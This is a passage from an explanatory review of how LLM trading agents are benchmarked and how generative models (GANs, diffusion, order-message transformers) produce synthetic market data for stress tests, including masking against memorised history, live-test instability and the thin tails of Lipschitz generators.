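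The researchers compared all four settings on one model, Step-3.5-Flash. With real names, it justified buying the distiller Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader", and it mentioned another share's jump on 18 October, a date it couldn't have worked out from the price data. With names and dates hidden, it wrote only about returns and volatility. Given only a list of stocks, it traded if the names were real and stayed in cash if they weren't. Memory changed this model's reasons for trading but hardly changed its returns. When it had access to the research tools, its median return was −2.11% with real names and −1.83% without them.

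Ten models then traded with full masking from January 2024 to April 2026. Zhu and colleagues split each agent's return into three parts:

return = market + style + selection

The market part is what shares in general earned. The style part comes from favouring a type of share, such as those that have recently risen. Selection is the remainder, and is the closest measure of skill in picking companies. The table shows five of the ten agents, the index, and the best of 18 conventional models trained on earlier prices. Returns and drawdowns are for the median run, and selection is an average over runs.

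| | Total return | Largest drawdown | Part from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | 24.5% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | 24.6% | −14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | 26.7% | +0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | 42.4% | −43.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | 45.5% | −77.8% |
| CSI 300 index | +36.9% | not given | not given |
| SFM (conventional model) | +86.6% | 7.4% | not given |

Five of the ten agents beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive selection figure, and it was barely positive. The rest of the profit came from owning shares, and the right type of shares, while they were rising. The drawdowns matter more for safety. All ten agents had a drawdown above 15%, so each would have broken the limit in the hypothetical stress test described earlier.

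Masking doesn't change the sequence of prices, which may be enough to reveal the date of a famous crash. The S&P 500 fell 20% on 19 October 1987, far more than on any other day, so a model could probably identify the date from the size of the fall. KTD-Fin's mask worked on fairly ordinary shares and months, so it will probably work least well on the days that matter most for a stress test. Masking also can't add a crash to a period that didn't have one, and it's little help in testing agents that trade on news.

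### Waiting for the market to supply the test

The best way to keep a model from recalling past market outcomes is to test it on data from after its training cutoff, but this only works if the developer has published the cutoff. The title of a 2026 audit of 91 papers on trading with language models, *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, suggests that many developers haven't, or that researchers don't report it.

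*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 82 trading days from March to June 2025, which were too recent for the models of the time to have read about. Newer models may well have read about them, so a test like this goes out of date. The paper also compared a falling market, from January to April 2025, with a rising one, from May to August. In the falling market every agent did worse than simply holding the shares, and in the rising market every agent did better. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first, so a developer who had tested only in the rising market would have picked the agent that did worst in the falling one.

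Live benchmarks go further and run agents on prices as they arrive, but usually with pretend money, so the orders still have no effect on the market. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, in which four types of agent, each run with five different language models, made one decision a day about Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. The paper concludes from results for August and September 2025 that the agents can trade profitably, and one combination of agent and model reached a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla. But Tesla's shares rose 47% in those two months, and simply holding them gave a ratio of 6.00.

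Two months is also a very short test. The best of 20 independent agents with no skill would show a Sharpe ratio of about 4.7 over that period, by Bailey and colleagues' formula. One type of agent had the same results, to two decimal places, with all five language models on all four assets. The researchers attribute this to its design, which combines the views of many sub-agents, but it seems at least as likely that the models' answers had no influence on its trades.

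The published results end on 30 September, ten days before the cryptocurrency crash, so no one could tell from them how the arena's bitcoin and ether trading agents would perform in it.

Rankings from live tests are unstable for the same reason. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on live prices from 13 April to 13 May 2026. During that month, pairs of models swapped places in the ranking by return between 19 and 29 times, depending on the agents' setup. Five models make only ten pairs, so some pairs swapped more than once. Scores for how well the agents used tools or followed rules were much steadier, with at most eight swaps, which is a good reason to record what an agent does in a live test as well as what it earns. In the 50-day *LiveTradeBench* (2025) test, doing well in one market didn't carry over to another.

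*TraderBench* (2026) criticises LiveTradeBench for needing 50 trading days for each test, which is too slow for a developer comparing many versions. Even after that wait, the test probably won't have included a crisis. If a serious crash happens once every five years on average, a test of 50 trading days has about a 4% chance of containing one.

*AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out that no one can run the same live test twice. If an agent fails during a market crash, its developer can correct the fault but has to wait for another crash to test the correction live. The developer could instead replay the first crash, but the next language model may have been trained on accounts of it.

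## How do generative models produce market data, and how closely does it match real data?

The oldest generators produce a series of prices, while most newer ones produce either snapshots of the limit order book or the individual orders and cancellations that change it. The survey *Diffusion Models in Finance* (2026) also divides the field into snapshot and order generators. The difference matters for testing because a simulator can run generated orders through an exchange's matching rules together with the agent's own, but it can't incorporate the agent's actions into a series of generated snapshots.

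### Two networks in competition

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into a fake price series. The discriminator receives real and fake series and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that a series is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

average of ln D(real) + average of ln(1 − D(fake))

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this total and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives real series a 0.9 probability of being real and fakes 0.2, the total is −0.33. If it cannot distinguish the fakes from real series, it gives every series a probability of 0.5 and the total falls to −1.39.

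*Quant GANs* (Wiese, Knobloch and colleagues, 2020) used this method to generate daily returns like those of the S&P 500. Its networks could take in a long stretch of earlier days at once, which allowed bursts of volatility in the generated returns to last for weeks. TimeGAN (Yoon, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2019) added another training objective, because a single probability for a whole series gives the generator little guidance about which step was wrong. TimeGAN compresses the data at each step into a short code and trains the generator to predict each code from the real ones before it.

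Later GANs produced orders instead of prices, but their training was still unstable and they could still suffer mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of output. *TRADES* (Berti, Prenkaj and Velardi, 2025) gives these two weaknesses as the reason for trying a different approach. Mode collapse would be a serious fault in a stress test, because a thousand generated crashes might each look realistic and still be near copies of one crash.

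### Recovering an order from noise

TRADES uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. During training, the software takes a real order, mixes random noise into it, and asks the network to work out what the noise was:

noisy order = √a × real order + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a falls from nearly 1 towards 0 over 100 steps, so noise gradually replaces the order. Training minimises the squared difference between the real noise and the network's estimate. For example, if an order's size is 1.5 on a standardised scale, a is 0.64 and the noise is −0.5, the network receives 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5), or 0.9. If it estimates the noise as −0.4, the squared error is 0.01 and the implied size is (0.9 + 0.24) / 0.8, or about 1.43. To create a new order, the software starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each step.

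The network also receives the previous 255 orders and the last 256 snapshots of the order book, each with ten price levels per side. It outputs one order with a price, size, direction, distance from the best price, time since the previous order, and type (market, limit or cancellation). The software adds that order to the history and generates the next one.

Berti and colleagues trained one model on Tesla data and another on Intel data, using 17 trading days from January 2015, and ran each on two later days. Each run started with 15 minutes of real orders, and then the model generated orders until noon. A typical run had about 50,000 orders. To judge the results, they trained a price forecaster on the generated data and measured its average error on real prices.

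| Data used to train the forecaster | Error on Tesla | Error on Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Real orders | 0.923 | 0.149 |
| TRADES | 1.213 | 0.307 |
| TRADES with one step instead of 100 | 3.146 | 0.486 |
| GAN | 3.453 | 0.699 |
| Market of 5,126 simulated traders | 1.870 | 1.866 |

Berti and colleagues describe TRADES as more than three times better than the next-best method, but they first subtract the error that remains even with real data. Without that subtraction, its error was 35% lower than the next-best method's on Tesla and 56% lower on Intel, where it was still twice the error from real data. They also compared the variety of the data by plotting one January day of Tesla trading on a two-dimensional chart, where the TRADES data covered 67% of the area that the real data occupied. The simulation was also slow, taking six hours on a graphics card to produce one hour of trading.

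*Painting the market* (Backhouse, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies diffusion to the whole order book by treating it as a picture. Each column is a moment in time and each row is a price level, with one layer for prices and another for sizes. The first 156 columns are real history. The last 100 begin as noise, and the model fills them in as photo software fills the gap left by a deleted object.

The pictures look plausible for Google's shares, but the Intel model suffered mode collapse, and everything after column 156 flattened into the most common values. The researchers attribute this to Intel's relatively large price steps, which keep the price still for long stretches and give the model little to learn from. The Google model generates too few large orders, which they suggest may be partly because they capped extreme values at the 95th percentile before training.

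The model's hundred updates would also cover only about a second and a half of trading in Google stock. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) reports about 380 million order-book messages for Google in 2022, or roughly 65 a second during trading hours.

### Order messages as a language

Other researchers treat the exchange's stream of messages as text. They turn each message into one or more tokens, the units that language models process and generate, and train a network to predict the next token. The loss for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss falls from 3.9 to 0.7 as p rises from 2% to 50%.

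Some of these networks are transformers, the design used in most chatbots, which look back at every token in a fixed window. Others are state-space models, which keep a running summary of the past and update it with each new input. With only one number in the summary, the update would be

new summary = A × old summary + B × new input

The model learns A and B during training. If A is 0.99, an input from 100 steps ago still has 37% of its original weight, but if A is 0.9, it has almost none. Real models keep many such numbers, so some can reflect the last few orders and others the last few hundred. The amount of computation per message doesn't grow with the length of the history, which suits a stock with 65 messages a second. LOBS5, the state-space model that Nagy and colleagues tested, has 35 million parameters and was trained on data from all of 2022.

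Some evidence suggests that these networks learn more than surface patterns. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model*, Li, Cucuringu and Zohren (2026) partly recovered the current imbalance between buying and selling from a small model's internal state, including for stocks it had not trained on. In *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, Acero (2026) trained transformers on artificial markets whose rules were known. In the simplest market, the model's loss was within 0.0004 of the lowest any predictor could reach without being told the settings.

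### One order's route through TradeFM

In *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) trained a 524-million-parameter transformer at the bank J.P. Morgan on orders in more than 9,000 US stocks. They illustrate how they encode orders with an imaginary order to sell 750 Apple shares at $182.50. It arrives eight seconds after the previous message, when the mid-price (halfway between the best buying and selling prices) is $182.48.

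The order's price is $0.02, or 1.1 basis points, above the mid-price. The software assigns the price, size and time each to one of 16 ranges, called bins, and combines the bin numbers with the action and the side into a single token.

| Feature | Value | Bin | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Add an order | 0 | 8,192 | 0 |
| Side | Sell | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Price relative to mid-price | +1.1 basis points | 7 | 256 | 1,792 |
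| Size | 750 shares | 7 | 16 | 112 |
| Time since last message | 8 seconds | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| **Token** | | | | **6,011** |

Each of the 16,384 possible tokens contains a relative price rather than a dollar amount, so the same token can describe an order for a $5 stock or a more expensive one. The model's input also includes how heavily the stock trades, whether the sequence covers the whole market or one participant, and how far the price has moved since the opening.

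The model uses up to 1,024 earlier messages to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software then lowers the probabilities of tokens that have already appeared and picks one at random according to the adjusted probabilities. If it picks token 6,011, it decodes it as an order to sell roughly 750 shares at about $182.50. It can't recover the exact size because the bin covers a range.

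The order then goes to a matching engine, a program that applies the exchange's rules. Nobody is bidding as much as $182.50, so the order joins the queue in the book. Suppose it reaches the front of the queue and the model generates an order to buy 300 shares at $182.50. The engine records a trade of 300 shares and leaves 450 waiting. It then recalculates the mid-price and returns it to the model as context for the next prediction.

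### Scoring the results

Testers traditionally check whether generated data reproduce the stylised facts of real markets. They can measure fat tails with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the returns' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for real returns over short intervals. Volatility should also cluster, and the direction of one return should barely help predict the direction of the next.

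TRADES and TradeFM both pass most of these checks, but the checks are loose enough that statistical models with a handful of parameters can also pass several of them. Data from real trading days sometimes fails them. On the Tesla day that Berti and colleagues examined, for example, the generated data showed the expected link between volume and volatility more clearly than the real data did.

A stricter method compares whole distributions. The table shows an invented example of the share of time a stock's bid-ask spread has each width in real data and in two generators' output.

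| Spread | Real data | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 2 cents | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| 3 cents | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 cents | 5% | 0% | 5% |

LOB-Bench uses the L1 distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two histograms. This is ½ × (0 + 0 + 5% + 5%) = 0.05 for generator A, and also 0.05 for generator B. Another common choice, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, is the largest gap between the two histograms' running totals. It is also 0.05 for both generators.

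Yet generator A never produces the 10-cent spread, which is the condition a stress test most needs. The Wasserstein distance picks this up, because it measures how far the misplaced share would have to move. Generator A has 5% of its data 7 cents from where it belongs, for a distance of 0.35 cents. Generator B has 5% of its data 1 cent away, for a distance of 0.05 cents. (LOB-Bench rescales the data first, so that it can compare results in cents with results in shares.)

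All these measures depend on somebody choosing what to compare. The alternative is to train a classifier to tell real sequences from generated ones. The usual score is the probability that it rates a random real sequence as more realistic than a random generated one. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it always rates the real sequence higher. This test can expose a fault that nobody thought to look for, although the fault might not affect any trading agent's behavior.

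### What the generators scored

Nagy and colleagues tested five generators on Google and Intel stocks, measuring spreads, volumes, the time between messages and how long orders wait before cancellation, among other quantities. LOBS5 had the lowest overall error, but a classifier could still usually distinguish LOBS5's Google data from real data, with a score of 0.83. A simple statistical model from 2010 did far worse, with a classifier score of around 1.

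Two RWKV models also did worse than LOBS5, although they are almost five times larger. They used a tokeniser designed for ordinary text and received no information about the state of the order book, so representing the market well seems to have mattered more than size. The comparison with the benchmark's one GAN is less fair, since the GAN trained on three days of data and LOBS5 on a year.

Backhouse and colleagues later ran their picture model on the same benchmark. On Google data, it had the best overall Wasserstein score but came second to LOBS5 on L1. They attribute this to a known tendency of diffusion models to get the general shape right but blur the detail. On Intel data, it did worse than every model except the GAN.

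*LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives newer scores for 13 models tested on five stocks in January 2026. The table gives KS distances for three of the stocks, averaged over LOB-Bench's measures in windows of 500 messages. The last column shows how far AMD's price moved on average when each model ran by itself for about 40,000 messages.

| Model | AMD | Microsoft | Electronic Arts | Drift in AMD's price |
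|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 0.060 | 0.066 | 0.049 | +$0.01 |
| Mamba3 | 0.106 | 0.163 | 0.125 | −$0.69 |
| Mamba3-4k | 0.128 | 0.134 | 0.113 | −$2.51 |
| GDN | 0.139 | 0.178 | 0.137 | −$1.27 |
| S5-120M | 0.142 | 0.214 | 0.135 | −$0.18 |
| S5-4k | 0.171 | 0.226 | 0.145 | +$0.09 |
| Statistical model from 2010 | 0.328 | 0.339 | 0.211 | +$0.01 |

Two samples of real trading differ from each other, so even recorded data have a distance score above zero. For each stock, the best neural network's score is about twice the recorded data's, and the statistical model's is four to five times the recorded data's.

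The TradeFM paper compares its model only with simpler methods. The closest of these was a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each order briefly raises the chance of more orders. For returns over ten seconds, TradeFM's KS distance from real data was 0.013 and the Hawkes process's was 0.039 (lower is closer). On bid-ask spreads, the Hawkes process was slightly closer, at 0.218 against 0.238. TradeFM's result on spreads is a weakness for stress testing, since a widening spread is one of the first signs that liquidity is disappearing.

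*FlowLOB* (Wang, Bacalum and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion. Its network learns the direction from noise to data along a straight line, so it can generate a sample in ten steps. Trained on eight Hong Kong stocks, FlowLOB came closer to the real data than four other generators in 30 of 32 comparisons at intervals of a tenth of a second and one second. At ten-second intervals it was no longer ahead, and a model that places orders at random from fitted distributions matched prices better. Each generated window covers 32 intervals, so FlowLOB did best on windows of about 3 and 32 seconds and worst on windows of just over five minutes. Most of the researchers work for Simudyne, a simulation company.

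No one has run all these models on the same stocks and dates, so the scores don't add up to a single ranking.

### Errors that build up

During training, a message model always predicts the next token from real history, but in a simulation it predicts from its own output. Any odd message it writes becomes part of the history for the next prediction, which may then be a little odder. If each message had a 0.1% chance of being odd, 39% of 500-message runs would contain at least one odd message, as would practically every run of 40,000.

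Nagy and colleagues compared generated and real data at increasing distances from the starting point. Errors grew with distance for every model they tested, and fastest for the RWKV models.

Short windows can be misleading. In the table above, the three models that looked most realistic over 500 messages had the largest drifts over 40,000. Mamba3-4k's simulated AMD price fell by $2.51 on average, while the real price hardly moved over the same periods. Its simulated Google price fell by $8.79 over about 73,000 messages, or about 19 minutes of trading at the 2022 rate. An agent that always sold short would look skilful in this market. A tester can detect the drift by first running the generator without the agent and checking how the price moves.

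*M3* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) identifies one cause of accumulating errors. Many models, including TradeFM, encode an order's price relative to the mid-price. In training, the mid-price comes from real data, but in a simulation the software calculates it from generated orders. If earlier mistakes have pushed it from $50.00 to $50.02, the next orders also land two cents too high and help to set the next mid-price. M3 instead measures prices relative to the day's opening price, which can't drift. This gives a much wider range of values to encode, so the model learns its own set of codes instead of using evenly spaced bins.

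The picture model avoids the problem within its 100 updates because it generates them all at once. But a two-hour simulation would require thousands of pictures, each starting where the last one ended.

The runs in TradeFM's published tests stop at 1,024 messages, which covers two to five minutes of trading in a stock like Apple and one to four hours in a thinly traded one. For heavily traded stocks, that is too short to cover an event like the 2010 flash crash, which took more than five minutes to unfold.

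### Ordinary days and unfamiliar stocks

A missing crash barely affects these scores. Suppose a generator perfectly reproduces 249 ordinary days of a 250-day year but omits the one crash day. If every day has the same weight, the L1 distance between the generated data and the full year is at most 1/250, or 0.004. In Nigmatulin and colleagues' test, recorded AMD data had an L1 distance of 0.162 from other real AMD data, so the missing crash would not be noticeable in the score.

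Some evidence suggests that generators fit volatile periods less well. Nagy and colleagues grouped Google's bid-ask spreads by market volatility at the time, and LOBS5 matched the real spreads worst when volatility was high. LOB-Bench weights each group by its share of the data, so these periods, which are a small share, have little effect on the overall score. A tester who cares about crises should look at the score for the most volatile group separately, even though it is based on fewer observations.

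TradeFM provides the best evidence that a generative model can cope with a change in the market. Its developers trained it on data from 2024 and tested it on January to September 2025, a period they describe as distinctly more volatile. The distance between its generated data and the real data stayed fairly steady from month to month, although a monthly average can hide individual days when the match was poor.

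Generators seem to work better on new stocks when their training data is more varied. The picture model trained only on Google did worse on Intel, by L1 distance, than even the collapsed Intel model. FlowLOB, trained on eight stocks, outperformed its rivals on a ninth in all 16 comparisons at the two finer intervals. TradeFM predicted orders in China and Japan only moderately worse than in the United States, but the paper doesn't report simulations of the Chinese or Japanese markets.

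Acero tested the effect of variety by keeping the amount of training data fixed and changing the number of different market settings in it. A model trained on a single setting had a loss of 3.57 on new settings, where the lowest possible loss was 1.34. That is like choosing among 36 equally likely tokens instead of 4. The loss came close to its best level only with about 256 settings. A decade of data from one calm market may therefore be less useful for training than a year of data from many different markets.

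A model can closely match real data for a stock it was not trained on and still simulate that stock's price response to new orders poorly. Electronic Arts was the only one of Nigmatulin and colleagues' five stocks that the neural networks had not trained on. The networks' KS distances for it were about the same as for AMD, but when the researchers added their own orders, the simulated price of Electronic Arts moved far too much.

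## Can a generator produce a crisis that its training data lack?

A generator can produce a deeper or longer version of a crash in its training data. It is much less likely to produce a crisis in which the market works in a new way, because the data contain no example of one. Someone has to add the new behavior as an assumption.

### More samples, same information

Generating more data doesn't make up for a short history. Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Portfolios*, prove this for a broad class of statistics that includes averages and variances. Suppose a tester uses a generator to estimate the average loss on crash days. The generator's own average differs from the real market's by an error a, which depends on the real data used in training. If the tester averages m generated losses, the chance of landing within b of the real figure is roughly

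Φ((a + b) × √m / σ) − Φ((a − b) × √m / σ)

Here σ is the spread of individual losses, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. If the error is larger than b in either direction, this chance falls to zero as m grows.

Suppose the real average is 8% and the generator's is 6%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The chance that a tester's estimate falls within 1 point of the real average is 24% with 4 generated crashes and 0.6% with 100. With 10,000 it is practically zero, because the estimate is then very close to 6%.

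If an agent fails 12 of 1,000 generated crashes in a stress test, another 100,000 runs would give a very precise failure rate for that generator's crashes, but the failure rate in real crashes would be as uncertain as before. *Beyond Monte Carlo* (2024) describes a diffusion model that can generate any number of data points without compromising their tail behaviour. The extra data stay consistent with the model, but the model may not represent the market accurately.

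A model's assumptions can add information that its training data lack. A developer who knows that extreme returns follow a particular distribution can build it into the model and estimate a once-in-a-century loss better than someone who relies on twelve years of prices alone. Cetingoz and Lehalle answer that nobody knows the process behind stock returns, so there is little reason to expect a chosen assumption to match it.

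### A test on 433 stocks

Cetingoz and Lehalle also built a generator, trained on daily returns of 433 large US stocks from 2010 to 2021. It uses GANs for 16 common factors, such as the movement of the whole market, and a separate fat-tailed distribution for the rest of each stock's movement. The table compares the median stock in the training data, in the generated data and in real data from January 2022 to May 2024. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so it is zero for a normal distribution.

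| | Training data | Generated data | Later real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss exceeded on 1% of days | 4.6% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Average loss on those days | 6.8% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Excess kurtosis | 11.8 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

The generator reproduced ordinary bad days well but made the most extreme ones milder than those in its training data, which included March 2020. Its extremes were closer to those of the later period, which had no comparable crash. A portfolio with equal amounts of every stock had a largest drawdown of 38% in the training data. In the generated data it averaged 29%, and 95% of runs fell between 15% and 44%, so a few runs had a larger drawdown than any in the twelve years of training data.

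It did much worse on a strategy like the one that failed in August 2007, which buys recent losers and sells short recent winners. With a five-day look-back, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.75 in the training data and 0.77 in the later data, but the median in generated data was 0.08. Reshuffling blocks of real history gave 0.70. Cetingoz and Lehalle argue that standard training favours the largest sources of variation, above all the market's general rise and fall, while a portfolio with equal bets in both directions cancels most of those out. They designed their generator to correct for this, but it still lost the tendency of recent losers to outperform recent winners. Anyone testing such an agent on this data would learn little, because its strategy barely works there even in normal conditions.

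Real data can't show whether the generator or the short history is to blame, so they set up a case with a known answer. They treated the trained generator as the real market, had it produce twelve years of returns, and trained a second generator on those. With a 21-day look-back, the strategy's true Sharpe ratio was 0.07 in the first generator's market, but its median under the second generator was −0.25. With a 61-day look-back, the figures were −0.21 and −0.61. They conclude that this type of generator is probably unsuitable for time scales longer than about a month.

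They also measured how much data a reliable answer would require. With twelve years of data, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio was about 0.3, too large to tell a profitable strategy from a losing one. Reducing it to 0.1 required 120 years of data, and no stock market has followed the same rules for that long.

### Why normal noise gives thin tails

There is also a mathematical reason to expect too few extreme moves. The random numbers, or noise, that a generator starts from usually follow a bell curve. Most neural networks have a bounded slope, which mathematicians call being Lipschitz: a change in the noise can change the output by at most L times as much. If zero noise gives a zero return, then

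|return| ≤ L × |noise|

A return larger than x therefore needs noise larger than x/L. With a single noise input, the probability of that is at most

2 × e^(−x² / 2L²)

The tails of real returns roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of a move larger than x is proportional to x⁻ᵏ. Cetingoz and Lehalle estimate k at 2.84 for the median stock. If k is 3, doubling x divides the probability by eight. In the formula for the network, doubling x raises the exponential term to its fourth power, so one in a million becomes one in 10²⁴. However large L is, the network's probabilities fall below those of the power law once x is large enough.

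*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) proves that no map of bounded slope can turn light-tailed noise into heavy-tailed data, and *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Oriol, 2021) derives a version of this result for GANs. The limitation is more severe when the noise has a fixed range. *Pareto GAN* (2021) shows that a network using such noise might fit any training set and yet give exactly zero probability to everything beyond some limit.

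For an example, measure returns r in units of daily volatility and suppose that

P(|r| > x) = 0.01 × (x/3)⁻³ for x of 3 or more

The simplest generator multiplies normal noise by a constant. A constant of 1.16 makes it agree with the power law at x = 3.

| Size of move (daily volatilities) | Probability under the power law | Probability from the generator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
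| 10 | 0.00027 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 20 | 0.000034 | about 10⁻⁶⁵ |

Under the power law, a move of 20 daily volatilities happens about 3.4 times in 100,000 trading days, or about once in 120 years. The one-day crash of October 1987 was about that size if normal daily volatility is 1%. The generator would never produce a move that large in practice.

### What a steeper network can do

The theorem describes what happens as moves grow without limit. Engel, Lee and Stillman (2026) base their argument on it in *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*, but concede that it matters little at the levels where firms measure risk. In the example above, a curved map can follow the power law exactly from 3 to 20 daily volatilities if its slope rises from about 3 to about 29 over that range, which a network can achieve.

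Training provides little information about where the network should be steep. If returns followed this power law, twelve years of daily data would contain about 30 moves beyond 3 daily volatilities, but on average only 0.8 beyond 10 and 0.1 beyond 20. Past the largest move in the data, the shape of the tail depends on the network's design and on chance during training.

Engel and colleagues' experiments suggest that a generator can produce too many extreme moves or too few. They trained generators on an artificial market with small everyday moves and occasional large jumps, so that they knew the true frequency of every move. In the mildest version, a flow-matching model and a diffusion model both came within 8% of the right number of moves beyond four standard deviations. When the jumps were rarest and largest, flow matching produced 2.8 times the right number and diffusion 35 times, while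 another flow model, OT-Flow, produced a tenth of it. A stress test on the diffusion model's output would fail agents for losses that hardly ever happen.

Their own method stayed between 85% and 94% of the right number in every version. It gives each real observation an equal share of the noise and generates new data by interpolating between neighbouring observations. This preserves how often extreme days occurred. But a point between two recorded days can't be worse than the worse of the two, so the method can't produce a fall larger than any in its data.

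### Giving a generator fat tails

The most direct remedy is to feed the network fat-tailed noise, such as noise from a Student-t distribution. Pachebat (2026) notes in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* that this can make training unstable.

Another remedy comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large observations. The developer estimates k from the largest losses in the data and stretches the generator's output to match. A common estimate is

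k = 1 / average of ln(loss / threshold)

taken over all losses above the threshold. With losses of 4%, 5%, 6% and 10% and a threshold of 3%, k is 1.48. Without the 10% loss it is 2.01. The estimated chance that a loss above 3% also exceeds 20% is 6.0% in the first case and 2.2% in the second, so a single day changes the answer almost threefold. Real estimates use more losses than four, but Cetingoz and Lehalle warn that they can still depend heavily on the choice of threshold.

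Pachebat compresses the data before training instead. The method replaces each value with the logarithm of one plus its size and keeps the sign, so a move of 20 becomes 3.04. This turns a power-law tail into a much lighter one that normally distributed noise can approximate, and reversing it after generation restores the extremes. On artificial data with 100 variables and the heaviest tails tested, 2% of training runs failed badly, compared with 46% to 59% for three earlier methods. The reversal also magnifies errors. If the network outputs 3.54 when it should output 3.04, the move comes out as 34 instead of 20.

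According to Engel and colleagues, Tail-GAN's training scores generated paths on two measures of loss for a fixed set of benchmark strategies. One is value at risk, the loss a strategy exceeds on, say, 5% of days, and the other is expected shortfall, the average loss on those days. Scoring paths this way is closer to the purpose of a stress test than matching whole distributions. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of methods for generating rare events, credits Tail-GAN with letting firms test portfolios against severe shocks that past data don't fully represent. But the scores still come from past data, and an agent may trade quite differently from the benchmark strategies.

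A generator may produce the right number of extreme days but put them in the wrong order. In the artificial market that *Interpretable Allocation and Model-Predictive Rebalancing of Equity Portfolios* (2026) used, bursts of volatility faded within about a day, faster than in real data. According to the paper, this may have affected the depth of drawdowns. An agent has time to recover between 5% falls that come one at a time, but four in a week would cost it about 19% before it had a chance to recover.

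### Asking for a stressful market

Waiting for a generator to produce a crisis by chance is slow, so many researchers design generators that can produce one on request. They train the generator on examples labelled with a market condition, such as the volatility at the time, and the user then sets the label for new data. *Generative Adversarial Networks Applied to Synthetic Financial Scenarios Generation* (2022) used the price of insurance against an Italian government default as the label for a debt crisis. Average returns fell in both portfolios it examined, and fell more in the financial portfolio than in the energy one, as one would expect when a government might default.

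A text prompt can work the same way. Software turns a request such as "a sudden fall with few buyers" into a list of numbers, which the generator uses as the label. Users can describe any crisis, including one that has never happened, but the output depends on the market data that was paired with similar descriptions in training. If the training data included nothing similar, the generated scenario may look like a crisis but not behave like one.

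Few researchers check whether the generated market has the condition the user asked for. Wang and colleagues checked this for FlowLOB, their generator of order books for Hong Kong stocks, which has controls for trend, volatility, liquidity and order imbalance (the balance between waiting buy and sell orders). They kept the preceding market history fixed, set one control to a value from the top or bottom 5% of the training data, and generated what came next. They then measured how far the result was from real periods in the same 5%, and compared that with the distance when the control was left at its actual value.

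The controls brought the data closer to the requested extreme in 42 of 48 cases. The 48 cases covered two stocks, three time intervals, four controls and both directions. One of the stocks, 9999.HK (the games company NetEase), was not in the training data, and the controls brought the data closer to the extreme in 22 of its 24 cases. The table shows some results for that stock.

| Request | Interval | Distance without the request | Distance with the request |
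|---|---|---|---|
| Low liquidity | 1 second | 0.547 | 0.135 |
| High volatility | 1 second | 0.366 | 0.163 |
| Falling price | 1 second | 1.66 | 1.65 |
| Low liquidity | 10 seconds | 0.305 | 0.302 |
| High volatility | 10 seconds | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| Falling price | 10 seconds | 6.14 | 9.41 |

The controls for liquidity and volatility were clearly useful at one-second intervals but had little effect at ten seconds. Asking for a falling price made almost no difference at one second and moved the data further from real falls at ten. The same happened at ten seconds for Tencent, which was in the training data. This weakness matters for stress tests because most testers would ask for a falling price first. The criterion requires only some improvement, however small, so all of these results count as passes except the falling-price results at ten seconds.

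The requested extremes were also fairly ordinary. FlowLOB trained on eleven weeks of trading, from September to mid-November 2025. A Hong Kong trading day contains about 620 of FlowLOB's 32-second windows, so on average about 30 a day fall in the most volatile 5%. NetEase was a new stock for the generator, but it trades on the same exchange as the others, and the test data came from the following month.

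### Bad luck and new rules

Suppose a market alternates between calm and turbulent periods, and each turbulent day has a 90% chance of being followed by another. A generator that has learned this probability from data whose longest turbulent period is 20 days can still produce one of 50 days or more. About one turbulent period in 175 would last that long. Such a period is a rarer outcome of a regime already in the training data, and a tester who generates enough data will eventually get one.

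However many scenarios it draws, a generator will not produce a market in which lenders demand their money back from every fund on the same day if nothing like that happened in the training period. The market's rules have to change first. "Rules" here means everything the generator holds fixed, including unwritten habits and relationships.

In Cetingoz and Lehalle's generator, each stock's sensitivity to the 16 factors never changes, and whatever the factors don't explain is independent across stocks. When the factors become more volatile, stocks move together more, so the generator can imitate the rising correlations of a general crash. In August 2007, however, hundreds of stocks seem to have moved together because the same funds were selling them. Unless one of the 16 factors already captured that shared ownership, the generator could not produce a similar episode.

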